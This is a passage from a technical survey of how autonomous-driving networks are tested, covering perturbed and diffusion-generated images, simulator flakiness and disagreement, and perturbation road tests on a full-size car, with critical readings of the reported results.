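The new network then drove on two additional roads while PerturbationDrive altered its images, using every perturbation at all five levels. The controller calculated the correct command for each moment without controlling the car. The team used these images and commands to train the network for one more pass, then compared the original and retrained networks on separate test roads, some of which differed greatly from the training roads.

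| Condition | Success before | Success after | Failures before | Failures after | Jitter before | Jitter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% | 5 | 3 | 2.32% | 5.20% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | 12 | 6 | 4.18% | 3.93% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 8 | 3 | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 9 | 3 | 3.08% | 4.39% |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% | 6 | 5 | 2.56% | 4.47% |
| Moonshine | 21% | 78% | 11 | 3 | 2.68% | 3.98% |
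| Starry | 21% | 78% | 11 | 3 | 2.78% | 3.29% |
| Dark/overcast | 5% (reported) | 85% | 7 | 2 | 2.66% | 3.33% |

The 5% success rate for dark conditions is almost certainly a mistake. The paper describes 15 test roads, but every other success rate in the table matches its failure count only if there were 14. For example, 12 failures on 14 roads give a success rate of 14%, as reported for fog. The seven failures in dark conditions would give 50%, so the table may be missing a zero. Lambertenghi and colleagues call darkness the most challenging condition and highlight a gain of 80 points, but the corrected gain is 35 points. Fog was the hardest condition for the original network, and the largest gains were 57 points, under moonshine and starry skies.

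With that correction, average success in the seven weather and lighting conditions rose from 35% to 74%. Before retraining, the network did much worse in most of these conditions than in clear weather, but afterwards it still did worse only in fog and at dawn.

The perturbations can't account for all of the improvement, because the network had also trained on two new roads. Its success rate rose from 64% to 78% even in clear weather, where the images are unaltered. The retraining data also came from the network's own driving, so it probably included moments when the car had strayed, along with the commands needed to bring it back. Bojarski and colleagues added shifted images to their training data to teach the same kind of recovery. To isolate the effect of the perturbations, the team would have had to retrain a second copy of the network on the same two roads with unaltered images.

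Steering became less smooth in seven of the eight conditions. Part of this may be a side effect of the scoring, which measures jitter only on successful drives. The retrained network completed more roads, and the additional ones may have been harder to drive smoothly. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase in clear weather, where the network went from 9 completed roads to 11. The two extra roads would need an average jitter of about 18% to raise the overall figure from 2.32% to 5.20%.

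### Generating new scenery with diffusion models

A simple filter can lay snowflakes over an image, but it can't move a road into a desert. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used generative models for this purpose. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise step by step, guided here by a text description. The team compared three methods:

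- **Instruction editing** changes the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn".
- **Inpainting** keeps the road exactly as it is and repaints everything else. The simulator supplies a mask that marks the road.
- **Inpainting with refinement** then adds some noise to the inpainted image and redraws all of it, using the edges in the original as a guide, so that the road blends in with its new surroundings.

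These models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive images could look drastically different. Baresi and colleagues therefore used their output to train a faster network, a CycleGAN, for each combination of method and condition. CycleGAN works poorly on images unlike its training data, but here it only had to process images from one simulator. The CycleGAN took 12.3 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run by about 2%.

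The team also made Udacity pause until each new image was ready, so a slow perturbation could not delay the steering. Lambertenghi and colleagues could have included zoom blur if they had paused the simulator in the same way.

### Checking that the road is still the same

A generated image can't be used as a test if its road bends the opposite way from the road in the original. Baresi and colleagues check for this automatically. A segmentation network marks the road in both images, and the software scores the similarity of the two shapes from 0 to 1 and rejects any generated image that scores below 0.9. It rejected about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% of those from inpainting with refinement and less than 1% of those from plain inpainting.

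The researchers then asked people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of images. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs, and they judged the road to have changed in 23 of these. The automatic check had accepted three of the 23. Baresi and colleagues report a 3% error rate, calculated over all 87 pairs, but the check missed 13% of the images that people considered invalid. It also rejected 16 of the 64 images they considered valid, which wastes time but doesn't make a test unfair.

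The images in this survey came from the diffusion models, while the driving systems received images from the faster CycleGAN networks. The automatic check also covered the CycleGAN images, but the survey doesn't show how often people would have disagreed with the check on those images.

The check also can't detect a change in grip. Baresi and colleagues excluded rain and snow because a slippery road might require different steering from the same position, although they kept a "winter" setting. Lambertenghi and colleagues, by contrast, accepted snow as a valid image filter.

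### Which failures depend on realistic images

Baresi and colleagues tested four lane-keeping systems in nine generated conditions, including desert, forest, night and a dust storm. They used three methods, for a total of 108 simulations. The table shows the number of lane departures and collisions.

| System | Udacity's own conditions | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
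|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 7 | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 11 | 104 | 11 | 14 |
| Epoch | 5 | 151 | 41 | 28 |
| Vision transformer | 8 | 49 | 33 | 46 |

The generated conditions caused 600 failures, compared with 31 under Udacity's own conditions. Instruction editing caused 411 of the 600, but people rated its images the least realistic of the three methods. Its images were also the furthest from the driving systems' training data. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the unrealistic look may have misled the systems.

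The choice of method changes which system looks more robust. DAVE-2 failed more than twice as often as the vision transformer under instruction editing. Under inpainting with refinement, which produced the most realistic images, DAVE-2 failed four times and the transformer 46 times. The large total number of failures is therefore weak evidence about how often these systems would fail in real deserts or dust storms. The failures in the refined images are stronger evidence, but there are only 92.

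The team also applied the approach to InterFuser, a system with three cameras and a lidar, on ten CARLA scenarios. InterFuser ran no red lights and hit no vehicles in the original scenery. In the generated scenery, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, though over more drives. The red-light result needs a further check because the software compared the shapes of the traffic lights before and after the change, which would not detect a light that had turned from red to another colour.

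After further training on a mixture of original and generated images, the four lane-keeping systems had 35% fewer failures on average in Udacity's own conditions.

### Rain by the millimetre

Newer methods can change the weather throughout a video. According to *RealMaster* (2026), changing the text prompt can add falling rain, wet reflections or settled snow to rendered scenes. *NeuralSRender* (2026) describes a similar model that also uses the simulator's data on geometry and materials. For a closed-loop test, such a model must produce each image before the driving system's next command.

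*GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reconstructs real scenes with Gaussian splatting and adds rain to them. A diffusion model makes the scene look wet, and a separate program adds streaks and haze based on measurements of real raindrops. The tester can set the rainfall in millimetres per hour instead of choosing an arbitrary severity level.

They tested UniAD in closed loop in clear weather and at three rainfall rates. When another car cut in ahead, UniAD avoided it in clear weather and at 1.2 mm/h but hit it at 8.5 and 12 mm/h. It didn't hit a stationary car ahead at any rainfall rate. Even in clear weather, UniAD came within 0.11 seconds of hitting the car that cut in, so the collisions in heavier rain are less striking than they sound. Eight test settings are too few to establish a rainfall rate at which UniAD becomes unsafe.

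The look of a simulator's images can decide whether a system passes, even without added weather. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a 450-metre street in Munich in CARLA and tested a DAVE-2 network that had driven the real street without failing. With CARLA's ordinary images, the network failed in all three runs, after about a fifth of the route. With images from a Gaussian splatting model of the real street, it completed all three. The network and the simulated car were the same in both cases, so the ordinary images must have caused the failures. Three runs on one street are a small sample, and even in the successful drives, two thirds of the recorded positions lay outside the corridor that the team used for comparison with the real drives, by half a metre on average.

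## How far simulators agree with themselves, with each other and with small physical cars

The Munich network passed or failed depending on how CARLA rendered the street, so a test can fail because of a problem with the simulator rather than the driving system. Several teams have therefore tested the simulators themselves, starting with whether a simulator gives the same result when the same test is repeated.

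### Does the same test give the same verdict twice?

Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when neither the test nor the software has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often this happens in driving tests. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driver and ran each test ten times. Each combination had 1,000 tests, except the one with TransFuser, which had 100 because a single drive took 12 minutes.

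The table shows the share of tests that both passed and failed within ten runs, for each of four requirements.

| Simulator and driver | Staying in lane | Distance to other cars | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
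| BeamNG.tech, BeamNG.AI in a town with traffic | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG.tech, BeamNG.AI on SBFT competition roads | 1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver. In a town with other cars and a junction, most of the lane-keeping verdicts changed, but on the empty roads of the SBFT competition, only 9 of 1,000 did. The tests in the road competitions are therefore fairly repeatable. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the study behind SDC-Scissor, reports a slightly higher rate of flaky tests, 1% to 5% depending on the definition of failure, and its team discarded those tests.

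Discarding tests whose results vary between runs can throw away useful evidence, because a driving system that avoids a crash only some of the time has a problem worth investigating. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 such tests in CARLA, and only one showed something physically impossible, a street that disappeared. In others, Pylot hit another vehicle on some runs and missed it on others.

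Amini and colleagues found that Pylot's and TransFuser's networks always gave the same output for the same input, so the variation must have come from the simulator or from its exchange of data with the driver. Likely causes include small timing differences and the random noise that both simulators add to camera images.

### Flaky routes in Bench2Drive

A more recent study gives reason to doubt results from Bench2Drive, one of the main leaderboards. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran TransFuser++ ten times on each of the benchmark's 220 routes. The number of traffic violations varied between runs on 96 routes (44%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with its own driver, it varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

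In one of the flakiest CARLA scenarios, another car cuts in on a motorway. In one run, the other car got ahead of the car driven by TransFuser++ before changing lanes, and the crash brought the tested car to a stop. In another run, the other car changed lanes while still behind, and the tested car recovered from a milder collision and finished the route.

The 44% overstates how often a route changes from a pass to a fail. A car that hits one vehicle on one run and two on the next counts as flaky, although it fails both times. The number of violations for driving too slowly varied most, and Bench2Drive leaves these out of its driving score. But collisions with other vehicles, which matter on any leaderboard, varied too.

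Even a much smaller number of unstable routes would make close results unreliable. If 40 of the 220 routes had an even chance of success, an unchanged system's success rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points after a single run could easily be luck.

On 217 of the 220 routes, two runs differed within the first three observations that CARLA sent to the driver. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that the main cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario. They also report that pairs of runs were less than 10% similar after 12 seconds, but their measure multiplies the similarities of all 480 observations and commands up to that point. An average similarity of 99.5% is therefore enough to push the product below 10%.

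### How one changed verdict can reorder two tools

Suppose two tools each sort a suite of 20 tests, eight of which failed in the simulator. One of the eight is a flaky road, X. Tool A puts the failures in positions 1 to 6, 9 and 10, with X third. Tool B puts the seven other failures in positions 1 to 7 and X in position 15.

| | APFD of tool A | APFD of tool B |
|---|---|---|
| X recorded as a failure | 0.775 | 0.756 |
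| X recorded as a pass | 0.761 | 0.825 |

If the car happens to stay in its lane on X, tool B wins by a larger margin than it would otherwise have lost by. This changes only one verdict in 20, the upper end of the range the SDC-Scissor team observed.

Averaging over many suites removes much of this chance effect if the simulator drives the roads again for each suite. Averaging doesn't help when every suite reuses the same stored verdicts, as in the 2026 prioritisation competition, where the top two tools were 0.01 apart. Nobody knows how many verdicts in SensoDat would change on a second run, and Birchler and colleagues encourage others to study flakiness with the dataset.

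### What running tests again gains

Repeating a test helps catch failures that occur only on some runs. A test that fails on one run in ten has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. For Pylot, the single-run search found 19 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, and the repeated-run search found 66.

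The repeated runs also used ten times as many simulations. At the single runs' failure rate, 10,000 different tests would have revealed about 190 failures. Repeating tests is therefore a poor way to find many failures, but it is the only direct way to learn which verdicts are stable.

The corresponding figures for CARLA's built-in driver are inconsistent. Running each test ten times reportedly revealed 645 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while running each test once revealed none. But only 66 tests passed this requirement on some runs and failed it on others, so the other 579 must have failed on all ten runs, and a single run would have revealed them too.

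Amini and colleagues sought to reduce the number of simulations by training classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's result would vary noticeably if repeated. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 85% for the built-in driver, 82% for Pylot and 96% for BeamNG.AI in traffic. The score for the built-in driver should be about 91%, given its reported precision of 89% and recall of 93%.

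The team then used classifiers to decide which tests to repeat. Compared with a simple rule that reruns every test at least once, this cut the number of simulations for Pylot from 7,391 to 3,631. The reduction was smaller for the built-in driver, and for BeamNG.AI the number rose slightly. Each set-up needs its own classifiers, and the training data for each took 10,000 simulations, so the method reduces the total number of simulations only for a team that keeps testing the same combination of simulator and driver.

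Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a set-up before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours if each drive lasts five minutes. Ideally, every scenario in the main experiment would also run several times.

Another remedy is to rerun only the planning module instead of the whole simulation. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this using the messages that the modules of a driving stack exchanged during the original test. This reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time and cut the time needed to reproduce them by 44% to 78%. The method helps engineers debug a past failure, but doesn't show how often that failure would occur in new runs. It also requires a separate planning module, which DAVE-2 doesn't have.

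### Do two simulators agree?

A test can give the same verdict every time in one simulator and a different verdict in another. The perturbation results for DAVE-2 in Udacity and Donkey Car don't show how much the simulator matters, because each simulator had its own network. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same software in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

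The software, PeVi, warns a driver about pedestrians ahead. In each test, a car drove along a straight street and a pedestrian crossed from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to bring the two close together. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all with a collision or a near miss. Borg and colleagues called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

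They then ran each scenario in the other simulator. Of the 236 unsafe scenarios from Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. Of the 229 from PreScan, only 78 (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi detected the pedestrian in another 45, and in the remaining 106 the car no longer came dangerously close.

PeVi can't have caused those 106 changes, because it only gives a warning and never brakes. They must come from how the simulators moved the car and the pedestrian, or from how the team transferred the scenarios. The connection to Pro-SiVIC also lost about a fifth of its messages. The team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result, which they believe removed the effect of the lost messages.

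An engineer would also have drawn different lessons from the two sets of failures. The only pattern common to both was that PeVi failed whenever the car travelled at 72 km/h or more. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators and advise against guiding a search by measures that depend on a simulator's sensor models. The time to collision, which came from the simulated sensor, differed much more between the simulators than the distances did.

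Simulators also give different results in lane-keeping tests. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco tested three lane-keeping systems in BeamNG, Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator (*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 2025). When a search used only one simulator, on average 47% of the failures it found also occurred in the other simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two.

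### Counting only the failures that simulators share

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) combine two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, to predict what would happen in a *digital twin*, a simulator built to reproduce one particular vehicle. They call the two simulators *digital siblings* and use the Donkey Car simulator as the twin.

The method generates roads in each sibling and then runs every road in the other one as well. It groups roads with the same number of turns and a similar maximum curvature. For each group, it multiplies the shares of failed drives in the two simulators:

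$$p = p_1 \times p_2.$$

On roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, DAVE-2 failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product of the two failure rates was zero. It didn't fail on these roads in the twin. On roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, it always failed in both Udacity and BeamNG, so the product was 1, but it failed on only half of them in the twin.

The product favours agreement between the simulators but doesn't predict the failure rate. If a car fails on the same half of the roads in both simulators, the product is 0.25, even though the failure rate in each is 0.5.

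Biagiola and colleagues tested DAVE-2 and two other steering networks, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained one version of each on ordinary simulator images and another on images that a CycleGAN had altered to look like photographs. The table shows how closely the predicted failure rates correlated with those in the twin, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Network | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both combined |
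|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Ordinary | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur | Ordinary | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch | Ordinary | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| DAVE-2 | Photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, but its average of 0.55 was barely higher than BeamNG's 0.54, while Udacity averaged 0.47. The main benefit is protection against choosing the worse simulator, since a team without a digital twin can't know in advance which one that is. This protection is incomplete, because for Epoch with photo-like images the combination did worse than either simulator alone.

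Biagiola and colleagues could better predict which groups of roads would cause a failure in the twin when they replaced the failure rate with how far the car strayed from the lane centre, which also captures near misses, and took the smaller of the two simulators' values. With the two simulators combined, the average area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.60 to 0.66.

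The digital siblings method combines results only after each search has finished, so a search can spend time on failures that occur in only one simulator. MultiSim, by Sorokin and colleagues, runs every road in several simulators during the search and favours roads on which the car does badly in all of them. On average, 70% of its failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a single simulator. Adding a classifier that predicts which roads the simulators will disagree on, so that MultiSim can skip them, further raised the median number of valid failures.

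Most of the gain thus comes from using more than one simulator, and the choice between the two methods matters less. "Valid" means only that the simulators agree, so if they all model tyre grip wrongly in the same way, a valid failure may never happen to a real car.

### Do offline errors predict closed-loop failures?

Ul Haq and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, using PreScan for the simulated drives. They first checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. They matched 92 of 100 random simulated drives to stretches of real video with similar steering, then compared each network's average error on the simulated and real images.

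The errors differed by less than 2.5 degrees in 96% of the pairs for Autumn, 97% for Komanda and 66% for Chauffeur. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones. This is generous, because the 2.5-degree limit is larger than the networks' average errors on the full set of real test images, which were between 0.9 and 1.4 degrees. Chauffeur's error changed by an average of 2 degrees between real and simulated images, which is more than its average error on the real ones.

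The main comparison used simulated images for both kinds of test, so this weakness doesn't affect it. Large offline errors always led to serious lane departures when the network drove, but many lane departures happened without a large offline error. Failing an offline test is therefore a good reason to reject a steering network, but more testing is needed before approving one that passes.

Small errors that add up explain some of the missed failures, and averaging may explain others. If a network steers perfectly for 59 seconds and is wrong by 10 degrees for one, its mean absolute error over the minute is only 0.17 degrees. But a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase travelling at 36 km/h would move more than three metres sideways in that second, according to the offset formula given earlier. An offline test that reported the worst second as well as the average would reveal this failure without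 any simulation.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which offline testing alone would be enough. They found none in which the two kinds of test agreed with a probability above 71%. Even in the most favourable conditions, a team that skipped the simulation would get a different verdict in about three cases out of ten.

### Does simulation predict a small physical car?

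*Mind the Gap!* (2021) studies how well test results transfer between the Donkey Car simulator and the small physical car it simulates. According to Biagiola and colleagues, the study found no statistically detectable difference between the steering angles of three lane-keeping networks in the simulator and on the physical car.

This supports using the simulator as a stand-in for the car, but similar steering angles don't guarantee similar failures. A car that steers left and then right uses the same set of angles as one that steers right and then left, but only one of them may be following the road. To predict the car's failures, a simulator has to produce the same steering commands as the car at the same points on the road.

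Biagiola and colleagues drove the physical car by hand to collect 5,000 photographs for the CycleGANs, but ran all their failure tests in simulators. Their correlations therefore show how well two simulators predict results in a third, not on the physical car.

The same experiments give mixed evidence on more realistic images. On 25 random roads in the Donkey Car simulator, the networks trained on photo-like images completed 95% of their drives on average, against 69% for those trained on ordinary images. But Biagiola and colleagues describe the networks trained on ordinary images as the better drivers on the harder roads that the search generated. The photo-like images also made failures harder to predict, lowering the average correlation for the combined simulators from 0.66 to 0.44.

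Photo-like images did help in offline tests. For all three networks, the pooled steering errors from BeamNG and Udacity then resembled the errors in the twin more closely than either simulator's errors did alone. With ordinary images, this was true only for Chauffeur.

In Munich, by contrast, the network failed three drives with CARLA's ordinary images and completed three with realistic ones. It had learned to drive on the real street, so the ordinary images were unfamiliar to it. Biagiola and colleagues trained each network on the kind of images used in its tests, so more realistic images had less room to help. Such images therefore seem most useful for testing a network that was trained on real roads. Even a close match between a simulator and a toy-sized car is little evidence about a full-size car, which is much heavier and faster.

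### Do people agree with the verdict?

A test's verdict can be the same on every run and in every simulator and still differ from a person's judgment of what is unsafe. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, asked people to judge the safety and realism of tests that had passed or failed under the out-of-bounds rule.

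The judgements varied with the complexity of the test and with whether participants could interact with the car. Age also affected how realistic the tests seemed to them. Human opinion is therefore not a fixed standard for correcting the rule. The SDC-Scissor team raises the same concern about experts who assess test results for developers, because the experts' judgement depends on their experience.

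## Perturbing the sensors of a real car

In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues moved their perturbation tests from the simulator to a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat. They altered camera images and lidar point clouds in 72 ways and measured the effects in tests on recorded data, on the car's own computers and on a public street.

The paper lists 41 camera and 31 lidar perturbations, but its results section gives the camera total as 42. The correct number is almost certainly 41, because five severity levels for each camera perturbation and three for each lidar perturbation then add up to the 298 offline tests the paper reports.

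### Hardware in the loop and vehicle in the loop

In a *hardware-in-the-loop test*, the car's computers process replayed sensor data while the car stands still. Lambertenghi and colleagues used this stage only to time the perturbations. Other teams use it to study failures. *FaultGene* (2026), for example, describes a set-up that delays sensor messages, misaligns sensors and flips bits in the processors to see how the errors spread through the driving software.

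In the *vehicle-in-the-loop tests*, the Passat drove itself while a program intercepted the live sensor data, altered it and passed it on. The same term often describes a real vehicle linked to a simulator. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the simulator receives the real vehicle's position and moves a virtual copy to match. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) uses such a link to add virtual traffic to a real test track. The Passat tests used real parked cars and no virtual traffic.

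### Two driving systems on one street

The street was 450 metres long, with three bends, a speed limit of 30 km/h and no lane markings. Parked cars partly blocked the driving lane. The Passat drove at a fixed 20 km/h.

The camera system, a version of DAVE-2 with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, controlled only the steering. The team trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street, or about 2.7 hours at 30 images per second.

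The lidar system was Autoware Mini, a small Python version of Autoware. Its detector uses geometry instead of a neural network. It removes the ground from the point cloud, groups the remaining points into clusters and draws a box around each one. A planner then uses a detailed map to steer the car around the boxes. Satellite and motion sensors located the car to within about 2 centimetres, so perturbing the lidar could hide or distort obstacles but could not affect the car's estimate of its position.

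The experiment can't show whether cameras or lidars are more robust, because the sensor and the software changed together. The routes also differed, since the lidar drives began at the start of the street and the camera drives 70 metres further along.

### Perturbations that were too slow for the road

The time limit for altering a camera image was again 33 milliseconds. For a lidar point cloud it was 200 milliseconds. At 20 km/h, the car travels 1.1 metres in that time.

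Five camera perturbations were too slow to use on the real car: fog, rain, zoom blur, phase scrambling and Poisson noise. Fog took 288 milliseconds per image. It had caused DAVE-2 to fail almost half of its drives in the Udacity simulator, but it is unknown whether it would do the same on the road.

Eleven lidar perturbations took more than 200 milliseconds at least some of the time. Two detailed snow models took 22 and 36 seconds for a single point cloud. The paper's text describes a third snow model as fast enough, but its table gives an average of 874 milliseconds and no road result.

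The team's simplified versions of snow, rain and fog took less than 4 milliseconds to run, but they are not equivalent to the detailed models they replaced. Offline, the lidar system kept 77% of its detections under simplified fog, compared with 88% and 95% under the two detailed fog models. The simplified rain was also harsher than the detailed version. Road tests that use the simplified versions may therefore exaggerate the danger of real fog and rain.

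### From the strongest level down

Each perturbation began at its strongest level. If the car failed, the team tried the next weaker level, and it stopped at the first success. There were five kinds of failure:

- **Erratic start:** the steering swung so violently at the beginning that the drive could not go ahead.
- **Understeer:** the car turned too little in a bend and drifted outwards.
- **Oversteer:** the car turned too sharply and left its intended path.
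- **Out of road:** small errors added up until the car left its lane on a straight section.
- **Collision:** the car hit an obstacle, such as a parked vehicle.

Testing the strongest level first reduces the number of dangerous and expensive drives, but it assumes that a stronger perturbation is always more harmful. Offline, Canny edges, which draws the outlines of objects, had its largest effect at the mildest level, and simulated lightning had its largest effect at a middle level. The car passed with both at full strength, so it was never driven at the levels that were worst offline. Both had offline errors above 0.8 at those levels, higher than glass blur had at any level, and glass blur made the car fail.

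### What the camera network did on the road

According to the published table, 15 of the 36 camera perturbations tested on the road caused at least one failure. For each of those 15, the car still finished at one or more weaker levels of the perturbation.

The offline error in the next table is the mean squared difference between the steering commands for the altered and original images, averaged over the five levels. It measures how much a perturbation changed the network's output, not whether the original output was correct.

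| Perturbation | Offline error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Erratic start at levels 5 to 2, passed at 1 |
| False colour | 1.76 | Collision at levels 5 to 3, passed at 2 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Understeer at levels 5 to 3, passed at 2 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Passed at level 5 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | Passed at level 5 |
| JPEG artefacts | 0.35 | Oversteer at levels 5 to 3, passed at 2 |
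| Glass blur | 0.23 | Oversteer at levels 5 to 3, passed at 2 |
| Snow | 0.21 | Passed at level 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at level 5, passed at 4 |
| Zigzags | 0.02 | Passed at level 5 |

The two kinds of test put raindrops and glass blur in opposite order of severity. At full strength, raindrops had an offline error of 1.88, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 79 degrees at the steering wheel, while glass blur had an error of 0.50, or about 41 degrees. Yet the car completed the route with raindrops and failed with glass blur. The team drove only once at each setting, so the success with raindrops could be luck. The failure with glass blur is less likely to be luck, because the same kind of failure occurred at three levels in a row.

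Some successful drives were far from smooth. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured steering jitter as

$$J = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\left|s_{t+1} - s_t\right|,$$

where $s_t$ is the steering command at step $t$ and $n$ is the number of commands. Their 2025 simulator study used the same word for the car's sideways movement, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Histogram equalisation, which spreads an image's brightness values more evenly, had a jitter of 13.1 on the road, the highest of any perturbation, although the car finished at full strength. With zigzags it was only 2.7.

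### How well offline errors predicted failures

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the offline and road results using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For the camera network, offline steering error and failure rate on the road had a correlation of 0.56. None of the five worst combinations of perturbation and level offline were among the five worst on the road. They conclude that offline measurements don't reliably identify the most harmful perturbations.

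The correlation is somewhat better than it looks. With one drive per setting, every failure rate is either 0 or 100%, and even a perfect offline predictor can't reach 1 on such data. About half of the camera drives failed, which puts the highest possible value at

$$\sqrt{3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.87.$$

For the same reason, the lack of overlap is weak evidence. In the published table, 36 camera settings tied for worst on the road with a failure rate of 100%, so any choice of the five worst is arbitrary. The five settings with the largest offline errors all had errors above 2.6, and no perturbation that passed at full strength had an error above 1.9, so those five almost certainly failed on the road too.

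Offline errors poorly predicted which of the milder perturbations would cause failures on the road. The team road-tested six perturbations with an average offline error above 1.0, and all six caused a failure, but so did 9 of the 30 with smaller errors. Ul Haq and colleagues had found the same pattern in simulated tests.

### Lidar: missing obstacles and false ones

On the road, 16 of the 20 lidar perturbations caused at least one failure, usually a collision. Six caused a failure at all three levels. The offline score here is retention, the share of the system's original detections that remain after the perturbation.

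| Perturbation | Average retention | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38% | Collision at the two stronger levels, passed at the weakest |
| Random thinning of points | 74% | Passed at the strongest level |
| Fog (simplified) | 77% | Collision at all three levels |
| Rain (simplified) | 91% | Failed at all three levels |
| Impulse noise | 96% | Failed at all three levels |
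| Motion blur | 97% | Passed at the strongest level |

Lost detections and failure rate had a correlation of only 0.40, and their lists of the five worst settings shared two entries. Ties make this overlap count less reliable, as they do the camera ranking.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that brief gaps in detection caused many of the failures. Parked cars sometimes disappeared and reappeared from one point cloud to the next, which could have kept the planner from settling on a path. On successful drives, the system detected 94% to 100% of the vehicles within five metres, so the average detection rate can be high even when there are brief gaps.

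Retention also leaves out false obstacles. Added noise can form a cluster where the road is empty, and a planner that steers around it may hit a real car. This would help explain how impulse noise caused a failure at every level while the system kept nearly all of its original detections. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) report in *Seeing is Deceiving* that misleading lidar reflections made a full-size car, a Kia Soul EV running Autoware.AI at 8 km/h, stop for objects that weren't there. An offline score that also counted false obstacles would be a fairer test of how well lidar results transfer to the road.

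Processing time is a less convincing explanation. Two kinds of noise applied only to nearby vehicles took about 110 milliseconds per point cloud and caused collisions at every level, but cutting out parts of the point cloud took just as long and caused no failure.

Many of the collisions under the 16 failing perturbations happened at the same place early in the route, so the failures are not 16 independent pieces of evidence. Uniform noise, for example, stopped the car after 10% of its route, within the first 70 metres, which the camera drives skipped. The paper gives no failure count for lidar drives without a perturbation, so it is unclear how reliably Autoware Mini handled that place under normal conditions.

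The text and the table number the lidar levels differently. The text puts the failure under uniform noise at level 1, but the table puts it at the strongest level, and only the table fits the order of testing.

### Retraining for bad weather

To see whether perturbed images could prepare DAVE-2 for real conditions, the team made one altered copy of each training image, choosing the perturbation and its strength at random. They added the copies to the originals and trained the network further. They then alternated between the original and retrained networks on the full street, driving three times with each in every condition.

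| Condition | Original network finished | Route covered in its failed drives | Retrained network finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43% to 60% | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun and glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35% to 61% | 3 of 3 |

In the four adverse conditions, the retrained network finished all 12 drives and the original finished one. This is the study's most persuasive result because the disturbances were real and the networks alternated, which makes it unlikely that a change in the weather favoured one of them. None of the perturbations imitates a wet road surface, so retraining also helped with a disturbance the filters did not cover, as it had for SegFormer in rain.

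As in its 2025 experiments, the team gave the retrained network more training but didn't train a second copy on unaltered images for comparison. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the result, because it should also help in normal conditions, where both networks finished every drive and the average cross-track error fell only from 1.18 to 1.02 metres. However, three drives in the same mud or under the same sun provide much less evidence than three independent trials would.

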